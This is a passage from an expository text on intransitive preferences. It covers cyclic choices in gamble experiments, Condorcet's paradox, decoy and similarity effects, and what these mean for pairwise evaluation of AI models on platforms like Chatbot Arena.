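Butler and Pogrebna had 100 students make 33 choices covering 11 sets of three gambles, then make them all again later. One set was a control of a kind used in older experiments. In the other ten, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles, barely more than random choice would produce. But the students' answers were too consistent to be random. They repeated 68% of their individual choices, and in 366 of 1,000 cases they gave the same three answers to a set both times, compared with the 125 expected from random choice. Of those 366 repeated patterns, 117 were cycles. The more consistent half of the students also produced more cycles than the rest, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

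The average combines sets with very different results. In the set with X, Y and Z, 59% of the patterns were cycles, well above the maximum of one third for randomly drawn rankings. In the control set, 6% were. Students tended to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the reverse of the cycle predicted by the probable-winner rule that had inspired the design. Cycles in this reverse direction outnumbered probable-winner cycles by 19 to 7. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people choose in cycles than that they choose the probable winner.

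Birnbaum took four of the sets and presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He dropped two of his 24 students for answering almost at random. For 20 of the remaining 22, the most common pattern was transitive. Seven nevertheless showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns. Only one student's choices fitted the probable-winner rule throughout.

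Averages can hide cyclic choices. One student's answers varied for 21 sessions, then followed the probable-winner cycle every time in the last eight, in all four sets. The student's overall choice rates still satisfied the triangle inequality in every set. Records like this also conflict with the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test that each answer is an independent draw from a fixed mix of preferences. Birnbaum's participants reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions, so their preferences seem to have drifted.

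(Consistency is no guarantee of good judgment. Five of the 22 usually took the gamble with the narrower range of prizes even when the alternative paid at least as much whatever the colour. Two of them did this every time, and they agreed with their own earlier answers 99% of the time.)

For X, Y and Z, Birnbaum uses his model to estimate that 51% of the true patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's data were cycles of the more common kind, compared with 2% in his own experiment. His students came from another university, saw prizes in dollars, and played gambles that shared one draw, so they could compare the prizes colour by colour. He doesn't establish which of these differences mattered. The gap between the estimates is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed trait of people, or even of the gambles.

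### Evidence from response times

People take longer over close choices and make more mistakes on them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use this pattern in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* to separate preferences from noise. If a person picks A over B in 60% of trials and the picks of B are mostly slow, those picks are probably errors. The method infers a preference for A only if the person chose A at least as often as B within every time limit. A cycle counts only if every step meets this condition. One person's choices formed a cycle with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the 60% step failed. Another person's rates were 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three steps passed.

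They applied the method to two existing data sets, one with 960 choices from each of 60 people and the other with 200 from each of 30. Among the loops of gambles where the method settled every step, the median participant's preferences were cyclic in 19.7% of loops in the larger data set and 9.1% in the smaller. These percentages exclude loops with at least one unsettled step, which made up 79% of loops in the larger set and 46% in the smaller.

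Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive model can explain these cycles, even one in which preferences change from trial to trial. That conclusion depends on a fixed link between response speed and strength of preference. If the advisor who picks the nearest meeting place took equally long over every choice, two thirds of her choices on each pair would follow the cycle at any time limit. The method would then indicate a cycle, even though her preferences are transitive every day. People do usually respond faster when their preferences are stronger, so the finding is still good evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

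The most frequent cycles in these data also differ from the one in Tversky's example. People repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they started with. A lexicographic semiorder would produce this if the prize were the main attribute and people ignored small differences in it.

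### How common individual cycles are

Most people choose transitively between gambles most of the time. Researchers find cycles mainly when they look for them, using options that are close in overall value and trade one feature against another. In Birnbaum's experiment, which has the most repetitions per person and explicitly allows for error, about a third of the participants cycled at some point, and about one in seven patterns of choices was a cycle. He chose the sets of options because they had produced many cycles before, so these figures are probably too high for choices in general.

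Unfamiliar or missing information may also encourage cycles. Birnbaum describes an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues in which the options had unfamiliar features or lacked some information, and a later true-and-error analysis found significant cycles in 5 of 22 participants. (The cause there was a context effect: the comparison changed how people judged each option.)

Choosing between two AI answers resembles the choices that produce cycles, because the answers are often close in quality and differ in several ways at once. But the experiments on cycles used mostly gambles, so their rates don't transfer directly to judges reading text. Ordinary voting data can't show how often individual judges choose in cycles. On Arena, visitors type their own prompts and aren't asked to judge the same three pairs of answers twice. Measuring the rate would take an experiment that asks each judge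 to do so.

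## Cycles from pooling judges, prompts and criteria

The earlier example, in which consistent judges in groups of 40%, 20% and 40% produced a cycle, is a case of Condorcet's paradox, published in 1785. Three judges are enough to produce a cycle if one ranks the variants A-B-C, another B-C-A and another C-A-B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The cycle arises because a different pair of judges forms the majority each time.

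### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that judges with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of majority wins on any number of options. His proof uses two judges for each pair of options. To make A beat B among four variants, one judge ranks them A-B-C-D and the other ranks them D-C-A-B. Both prefer A to B, which adds two votes to A's lead over B, and they disagree about every other pair, which leaves the other margins unchanged. The same method works for each remaining pair, and the winner can be chosen freely each time.

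With n variants the method needs n(n−1) judges. Ten variants take 90 judges, and each winner gets 46 votes to 44, a win rate of 51%. Later proofs need far fewer judges, a number that grows in proportion to n/log n, according to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026). The winning margins are flexible too. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, cites a theorem by Debord that the margins, counted in votes, can take any values as long as they are all odd or all even. (As shares of the vote they are less free, because of the limit on win rates from mixed rankings.)

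A small panel can't produce every pattern of wins among options. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) gives a pattern on 23 options that no five voters can produce. In that pattern, each option beats exactly eleven others.

### Random rankings and real elections

McGarvey's theorem shows only that cycles are possible. To estimate how often they happen, theorists usually start by assuming that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three voters and three options allow 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle requires one voter for each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, or one for each of the three reversed rankings. The voters can divide up either set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

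With more voters the figure rises to a limit of 8.8%. If coin tosses decided the three majorities, it would be 25%. But a voter who ranks A above B is less likely than not to rank B above C, and the correlation between the two preferences is −1/3. In a large electorate the three margins are approximately normal with the same correlations, so the probability of a cycle is

1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) = 8.8%

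In Harrison-Trainor's table, the chance that no Condorcet winner exists is 25% with five options, 37% with seven and 49% with ten, again for very many voters. A Condorcet winner is even less likely when a small panel judges many options. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent*, reports that with three voters the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options, so four times as many options roughly halve it.

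A cycle somewhere in the list is even more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies the random-ranking assumption to a language model's answers and divides them into separate groups of three, each of which could independently contain a cycle. With many judges, each group has a 0.912 probability of having no cycle. For 30 answers, the probability that none of the ten groups has a cycle is 0.912¹⁰, or 40%, so the full list contains a cycle at least 60% of the time.

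Real elections look very different. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often ranked ballots produced no Condorcet winner. The last column gives the figure for random rankings with the same average number of options.

| Contests | Number | Average options | No Condorcet winner | If rankings were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) | 25% |
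| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) | 37% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 0 | 32% |

Both American cycles were close. In a Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In the other, an Oakland school board election, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

National surveys give similar results. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reconstructs voters' rankings from their ratings of parties and candidates in 253 elections across 59 countries. It finds a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's 2011 election, where the cycle disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

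Cycles may be more common in small groups. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, and 26% had no Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Ties can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so the share with a cycle at the top may be lower than 26%.

### Why random rankings overstate the risk

Under the random-ranking assumption, the population splits 50–50 on every pair, so chance decides every majority, however many people vote. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proved that for three options and very large samples, this assumption makes cycles most likely, unless the population's own majorities already cycle. If the population's majorities are transitive and none are ties, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows, because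 the sample's majorities come to match the population's.

The sample size needed to reliably avoid a cycle depends on how evenly judges split on the closest pair. Suppose 52% of a population ranks A-B-C, 24% ranks B-C-A and 24% ranks C-A-B. A is the Condorcet winner, but it beats C by only 52% to 48%. About a third of random samples of 101 judges would form a cycle, compared with a tenth of samples of 1,001 and almost no samples of 10,001. Successive versions of one AI product can be even closer than A and C, as some of Meta's pre-launch versions were.

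The exception for cyclic populations also matters. The 40-20-40 example is one such population, and *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number* (2022) confirms that some distributions of rankings make a Condorcet winner much less likely than random ones do.

Voters in elections probably avoid such distributions because, as Barbaro and Kurella argue, one or a few lines of conflict shape their preferences. Suppose the options lie along a line from left to right, and every voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite is the same or further right. Together they are a majority, and the same argument works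 in reverse for options to its right.

If judges differed only in how long they liked answers to be, their preferences among AI variants could have this structure. But variants also differ in accuracy, tone and caution, and with several dimensions the guarantee no longer holds. Some structure still helps. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that in one standard spatial model with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner exists 98% of the time for three options and 59% for 50. The low election figures offer little reassurance to a developer who shows dozens of variants to a small panel, because they come from contests with a handful of candidates and, usually, thousands of voters. A later section covers votes on the models themselves, which are better evidence.

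### Different prompts

Prompts can take the place of voters in Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one judge marks three variants' answers out of ten on three prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a program | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Write a letter of condolence | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Explain a historical event | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The judge's preferences are transitive on every prompt. But A beats B on the bug and the history question, B beats C on the bug and the letter, and C beats A on the letter and the history question. Pooling the three prompts therefore produces a cycle in which each variant beats the next 67% of the time.

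Counting wins ignores their size. C beats A twice by a single mark and loses to it once by seven. A's average mark is 7, compared with 6 for B and 5.3 for C, so averaging the marks produces a clear order even though the win rates don't. (This assumes that a mark means the same thing on every prompt, which people's marks often don't.)

A reward model, which scores each answer separately, could easily fit these preferences, but a single score for each variant could not reproduce the pooled win rates.

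The result also depends on what people ask. If 40% of prompts are about bugs, 20% about letters and 40% about history, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. These are the same win rates that the three groups of judges produced earlier. If more than half of the prompts are about bugs, the cycle disappears and A becomes the Condorcet winner. Similarly, B wins if more than half are about letters, and C wins if more than half are about history. A cycle could therefore appear or disappear because users' requests changed, even if the variants and the judge stayed the same.

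### Several criteria

Developers also compare variants on criteria such as accuracy, speed and cost. A team that adopts a new version whenever it is better on two of three measures is in effect using majority rule, with each measure counting as one vote.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied this kind of vote on MMLU, a set of test questions in 57 subjects, using results that the HELM evaluation project had recorded for 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. In formal logic, three of the models had these results:

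| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A team that chooses whichever model wins on two of the three criteria could replace GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, then with Qwen1.5, and then with GPT-4 again.

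Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. For each subject they took six measures: accuracy, running time, length in bytes, number of output tokens, and two measures of the probability that the model gave to its text. They tried every set of three measures with every set of three models that had complete data. Six measures form 20 sets of three, and 22 models form 1,540, so each subject had up to 30,800 combinations in which a cycle could appear.

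A search this broad will find cycles even if they are very rare. If each combination had a 1 in 10,000 chance of forming a cycle, and the combinations were independent, a search of 30,800 would find at least one cycle 95% of the time. The combinations overlap heavily, so the 95% is only a guide. Even so, the count of 51 is weak evidence of how likely a cycle is in any one comparison.

In a separate test in the same paper, which took three models and three measures at a time, the majority results were transitive in 98.3% of cases, compared with 94.4% for random rankings. The measures were four closely related measures of accuracy, plus time and length. Across sets of three to nine models, the results were always transitive with three accuracy measures, and almost always with two accuracy measures and either time or length. With one accuracy measure plus both time and length, they were transitive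 in only 81% of cases.

Two collections of results for other machine-learning programs fit this pattern. One scored six programs on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. On 60 of its 63 datasets, some program beat all the others. The other collection scored seven programs on accuracy, training time and running time. No program beat all the others on 19 of its 80 datasets, or 24%, the rate expected if three voters ranked seven options at random. Cycles are thus a serious possibility when the criteria conflict, but unlikely when they measure nearly the same thing.

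### Hidden groups of judges

A developer who sees only the win rates of 80%, 60% and 60% can't tell whether they came from three groups of judges, one judge with three kinds of prompts, or identical judges who each waver on every pair in those proportions. The developer could offer different variants to different people in the first case and use different variants for different tasks in the second, but neither would help in the third.

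Developers usually have a record of the prompts, so they can calculate separate win rates for each kind. Groups of judges are harder to detect. If every win rate is 50%, B may be everyone's second choice, with half the judges ranking the variants A-B-C and half C-B-A. B may also be the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other, with rankings of B-A-C and C-A-B. Both cases produce the same win rates, so collecting more votes doesn't distinguish them.

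It does help to know which votes came from the same person. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, and each judge votes on the pair twice:

- If every judge picks A with a probability of 60%, judges give the same answer twice 52% of the time.
- If 60% of judges always pick A and the rest always pick B, they give the same answer 100% of the time.
- If 20% of judges always pick A and the rest have no preference and guess, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

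Judges would also agree with themselves 60% of the time if half of them picked A with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 40%. Repeated votes alone can't distinguish this from guessing, so the judges need a way to abstain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that repeated votes show how much of the disagreement is lasting, abstentions show how much comes from forcing a choice, and a full account needs both.

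How much data a developer needs from each judge depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical estimation methods can't determine from anonymous votes how much the strength of preference varies between judges, even with unlimited data, but that two votes from each judge are enough. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that finding out which groups hold which rankings requires each judge to rank at least three answers. In the example where B is either everyone's second choice or half the judges' favourite, one full ranking from each judge would show which is true.

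## How framing and the alternatives on offer change a choice

A judge's preference often depends on how the question is put, and when it does, repeated votes and full rankings don't reveal what the judge prefers. A context effect is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by what else is on offer or by how the choice is posed. The three best-known effects appear when a third option is added to a pair. Others need only two options, so they can also affect winner-stays selection.

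### The attraction effect

An option can become more popular when a clearly worse version of it appears beside it. Huber, Payne and Puto first described this attraction effect in 1982, according to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reproduced it with gambles. When people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, 14% took the riskier gamble. Among people who were also offered a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, 28% took that same gamble, which has both better odds and a larger prize than the decoy. In a second experiment with smaller prizes, a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 21% to 37%.

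No mix of rankings can produce this result. Anyone who ranks the risky gamble first of three options also ranks it above the safe one, so under any random-utility model, adding the third option can only reduce the risky gamble's share of choices or leave it unchanged.

One explanation is that a third option makes a trade-off look better. Suppose car A gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, while car B gets 35 and costs $35,000. Moving from A to B costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon. If car C gets 36 and costs $42,000, moving from B to C costs $7,000 for one extra mile per gallon, which makes B look like a bargain.

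Buyers can do this sum only if the options are described in numbers. Frederick and colleagues therefore ran 19 experiments with options that people could taste, see or recognise, such as drinks, fruit and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no attraction effect in any of them. The share of people choosing the option that the decoy resembled rose in three experiments, stayed the same in two and fell in 14, partly because a few people chose the decoy. For example, adding watered-down grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The effect also disappeared for the gambles when a shaded wheel showed the chance of winning instead of a percentage. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate the five earlier studies they knew of that had found the effect with realistic options.

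The marketing researcher Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect should disappear when people care more about something else or don't notice that the decoy is worse. He maintains that it often appears in well-designed studies, especially when price is one of the attributes. It has also appeared in later work on gambles. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, decoys of this kind shifted people's choices even though people picked the decoys only 2% of the time.

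The decoy effect is probably weak among people who read AI answers, because the answers don't come with numerical ratings of their clarity or tone. According to *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, the effect also fades as the decoy becomes more like the better option, so a slightly inferior earlier version of a model would make a poor decoy.

AI judges can show the effect when the attributes are explicit. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates. One nurse had 3 years' experience of clinical decisions and 6 of patient care, and the other had the reverse. Adding a third candidate, with 2 years and 5 years, made both models more likely to pick the first nurse. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern in all six jobs and GPT-4 in five, and a warning about decoys did not remove it.

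### The compromise effect

People also tend to choose the middle option. *Deviations of rational choice* describes the classic experiment by Tversky and Simonson, in which people chose between cameras that differed in price and quality. People split about evenly when they were offered a cheap camera and a mid-range one. When they were also offered a better, expensive camera, about half chose the mid-range one and about a quarter chose each of the others.

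The ratio of mid-range to cheap choices went from 1:1 to 2:1, which breaks Luce's axiom. A group of people with different fixed rankings could still produce these numbers, because the mid-range camera's share did not rise. But everyone who liked the expensive camera best would have to prefer the cheap one to the mid-range one, which is hard to believe. More likely, people who are unsure whether price or quality matters more find the middle option easiest to justify.

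The compromise effect seems less dependable than the attraction effect, at least for gambles. In the gaze experiment, adding an extreme option shifted choices less than adding a clearly inferior one did.

### The similarity effect and the red bus

A new option can also take most of its support from the option it resembles. The economist Gérard Debreu used this to argue against Luce's axiom in 1960, with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers used buses in place of the recordings.

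Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Commuters don't care about colour, so they split evenly between the buses. Under Luce's axiom, the ratio of car to red bus stays at 1:1, and the two buses are also at 1:1, so each option must get a third. But the blue bus gives nobody a new reason to stop driving, so the sensible prediction is half for the car and a quarter for each bus.

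Near-copies can split the vote when judges pick their favourite from several AI answers at once. Suppose 60% of judges prefer each of two near-copies to an answer from an unrelated model. If those judges divide evenly between the near-copies, the unrelated answer wins with 40% against 30% and 30%, even though it would lose to either near-copy in a direct comparison. Comparing variants in pairs avoids this problem.

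### What can affect a comparison of two

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write an option's utility as a sum:

utility of A on a menu = A's own value + the effect of each other option + the effect of each pair of other options + …

The attraction and similarity effects each require one other option to change A's utility, while the compromise effect requires two, one at each extreme. But all three effects are changes in the choice between A and B caused by a third option, so in their standard form they need three options on display. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) give an example in which replacing the third option reverses the choice. A's own value is 0.1, B adds 0.6 to it and C adds 0.4, for a total of 1.1. B's own value is 0.2, A adds nothing to it and C adds 0.6, for a total of 0.8. If D replaces C, D adds nothing to A and 0.7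 to B, so A's total falls to 0.7 and B's rises to 0.9.

AI judges sometimes reverse their preferences in this way. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced the third answer. The smaller model reversed the order of the first two in 10.5% of cases, and the larger model did so in 7.1%.

In each winner-stays contest, the judge sees only two variants but may remember earlier contests. *Learning What to Want* describes an experiment in which children chose between stickers, and monkeys between M&M's, in three colours they seemed to like equally. After choosing green over red, for example, they tended to choose blue over red. If judges of AI variants do the same, a variant that has just lost is at a disadvantage when it returns.

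However, a slight initial preference could explain this result without carry-over. Three of the six possible rankings of the colours put green above red, and two of those also put blue above red. So if all six were equally common, subjects who had chosen green over red would choose blue over red two thirds of the time. Carry-over also requires a judge who sees successive contests and recognises the variants, which is unlikely when different people vote on anonymous answers.

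The wording or format of a choice can change what people choose even without a third option. In the experiments with gambles, replacing the percentage with a wheel raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 24% in one case and from 21% to 34% in the other, with no decoy present. These increases were more than half as large as those from adding a decoy.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar instability in people's ratings of AI conversations. One public collection had 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another collection, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had nearly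 the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and some of the difference in ratings may reflect differences in meaning. One request about a nuclear reactor involved ignoring alarms, while its counterpart involved suppressing automatic shutdown.

### Judging side by side and one at a time

A person may choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic. AI developers choose between the same two methods when they ask raters to pick the better of two answers or to score each answer separately.

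Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons, with ties allowed, for 500 pairs of AI answers. The results of the two methods differed on 59% of pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The two methods produced opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs on which both produced a winner.

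Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's direct choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the ratings and the direct choices agreed 63.1% of the time. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence that the method itself changes people's preferences.

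Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared the selected answers with those of a reference model:

| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
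| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who used side-by-side judgments would have seen a clear advantage for training on choices. With separate ratings, the advantage disappears.

Side-by-side comparison can magnify small differences, and when two answers are nearly the same, a trivial difference may decide the choice. Tripathi and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of the pairs when they saw the answers separately, but called only 2–7% of them ties when they saw them together. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer of each pair to make it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the direct choices, compared with 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Separate scores may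 be more stable partly because they are coarse, since a judge who gives most answers the same score will also miss small improvements.

### Why near-copies are easy to tell apart

In one version of Debreu's example, commuters choose between only two options at a time, and the blue bus arrives two minutes earlier than the red one but is otherwise the same. Almost everyone choosing between the buses takes the blue one. When the choice is between a bus and the car, two minutes hardly matter, and either bus still gets about half the commuters. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent these choices. If both buses are evenly matched with the car, all three have the same score, so the buses must be evenly matched with each other.

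Thurstone's general law can allow for similarity between two options through r, the correlation between a judge's impressions of them. If the options share most of their features, whatever makes a judge like one more on a given day usually does the same for the other. These shared changes cancel in a direct comparison, so the choice depends on the features that differ. Suppose impressions of each option have a standard deviation of 1 and the two averages are 0.3 apart. The better option wins 58% of the time if r = 0 and 75% if r = 0.9.

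Language models come in families of near-copies, such as successive versions of one model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether votes between them follow this pattern. They define the decisiveness of a pair as a multiplier k on the difference in scores:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = k · (s(A) − s(B))

For unrelated models, k = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

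### Near-copies in 1.8 million votes

The main data were 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models by how closely related the two were. They then dropped ties, kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, and fitted the scores and multipliers together. They repeated the analysis with about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models from 2025. The ranges are 95% intervals.

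| Relation | Example | Pairs in main data | k, 2023–24 | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

For a given difference in scores, votes were most lopsided between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

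The 2025 results are in the same direction but are weaker and much less certain. With a looser cut-off of 30 votes per pair, the three multipliers were jointly different from 1, but there is too little new data to show whether the effect is as large as before.

Related models also tied more often, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. This fits the intuition that near-copies are hard to tell apart. But when voters did pick a winner, they agreed on it more than the scores predicted. The size of this effect for versions depends on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19, and a model that estimates ties separately gives 1.21.

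Timing could have created a false effect, because Arena shows new models more often just after launch and its voters change over time. Estimating a separate score for each model in each week left the multipliers almost unchanged. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching at about the same time does not produce the effect.

Similar wording seems to matter more than similar meaning. In the 2025 data, decisiveness rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording and by 7% for similarity in meaning. Once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for similarity in wording, knowing whether two models were related added little. But in the 2024 data, formatting was the best single measure, and the family labels still helped. These are correlations. Related models may write alike and also share strengths that particular voters value,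 and Arena's votes can't separate the two explanations.

### Do the votes need a model with cycles?

Bakshi and colleagues also tested how well different statistical models predicted votes that had not been used for fitting. Plain Bradley-Terry had an average log loss of about 1.05 per vote. A model with four extra parameters for each language model, which allowed it to represent intransitive win rates, reduced this by at most 0.0002. It did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models that had no direct votes in the fitting data.

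A six-parameter correction based on how closely the models were related reduced the error by about 1 unit, mostly by predicting ties better. It also brought the odds between related models closer to the actual votes, whereas plain scores left them about 9% too close to even. It hardly changed the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied a correction derived from the older votes to the 2025 models, they couldn't establish that it improved predictions of which model would win.

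Because the multiplier k is positive, it changes how lopsided a win is, but the variant with the higher score always wins the majority. Arena's votes therefore depart measurably from Bradley-Terry without forming cycles. Small cycles could still exist among closely matched models, even if accounting for them doesn't improve these predictions.

### Three answers at once

Arena's votes compare two answers, so they can't test the red-bus prediction for choices among three or more. Bakshi and colleagues used AI judges instead. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models judged the answers in pairs and in threes. The researchers measured each answer's odds of being chosen over an unrelated answer, first with a near-copy of it as the third option and then with another unrelated answer of similar strength. The near-copy lowered the answer's odds by about 10%, with a 95% interval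 of roughly 5% to 15%. It drew votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the bus example predicts.

Much of this effect may come from combining prompts. Suppose two near-copies each have a Luce strength of 9 against an outsider's 1 on half the prompts, and 1 against the outsider's 9 on the other half. If the menu contains one near-copy and the outsider, each gets half the choices overall. If it contains both near-copies and the outsider, each near-copy gets 28% and the outsider gets 44%. The outsider's odds against either near-copy rise from 1 to about 1.5, even though choices on every prompt obey Luce's axiom.

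When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average change in the log-odds fell from 0.10 to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. The evidence from people is weaker. In ratings from 1,396 people who saw several answers on one screen, the red-bus pattern was clear for only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

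### When the challenger is a near-copy

In winner-stays selection, the challenger is usually a modified copy of the incumbent, and the extra decisiveness makes a real improvement easier to detect. If a challenger's score implies a win rate of 52%, a multiplier of 1.37 raises its share of the decisive votes to 52.7%. At Arena's tie rates, it takes about 2,400 votes to separate that result from 50% by two standard errors. An unrelated challenger with the same score would need about 3,800, even though it would tie less often.

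Direct votes are also the best way to decide between two versions. In simulations based on the fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the win rate between a new version and its predecessor. The typical error was 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 direct votes between them, and 3.0 points with scores from 1,000 votes between the new version and unrelated models. Adding more indirect votes barely reduced the error, because plain Bradley-Terry doesn't account for the extra decisiveness of direct votes between versions.

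A series of wins over near-copies exaggerates progress against everything else. Suppose ten successive versions each win 57% of decisive votes against the one before. Adding up the log-odds suggests that the last version would win 94% of the time against an unrelated model that was evenly matched with the original. If k is 1.37 for each step, the correct figure is 89%. The gap could be larger for successive checkpoints inside a company, which may be even more alike than the public versions on Arena, but nobody has measured it there. A developer can avoid the problem by also comparing each version with an outside model, as Meta did using GPT-4o.

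Near-copies may also differ only in trivial details. If a new version differs from the incumbent mainly in length or formatting, those features can give it a clear majority over the incumbent while barely changing its results against unrelated models.

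## What a single score reports when votes cycle

Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to their votes whether or not the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. When the sum isn't zero, the fitting program still finds one best set of scores, and its output doesn't show that those scores can't reproduce the win rates. More votes make the scores more precise, but their predictions are still wrong.

### The best fit to a cycle

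In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The ranking is therefore A, C, B, and the scores imply these win rates:

| Match-up | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 63% |
| B against C | 60% | 43% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

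Two of the three predictions have the wrong winner.

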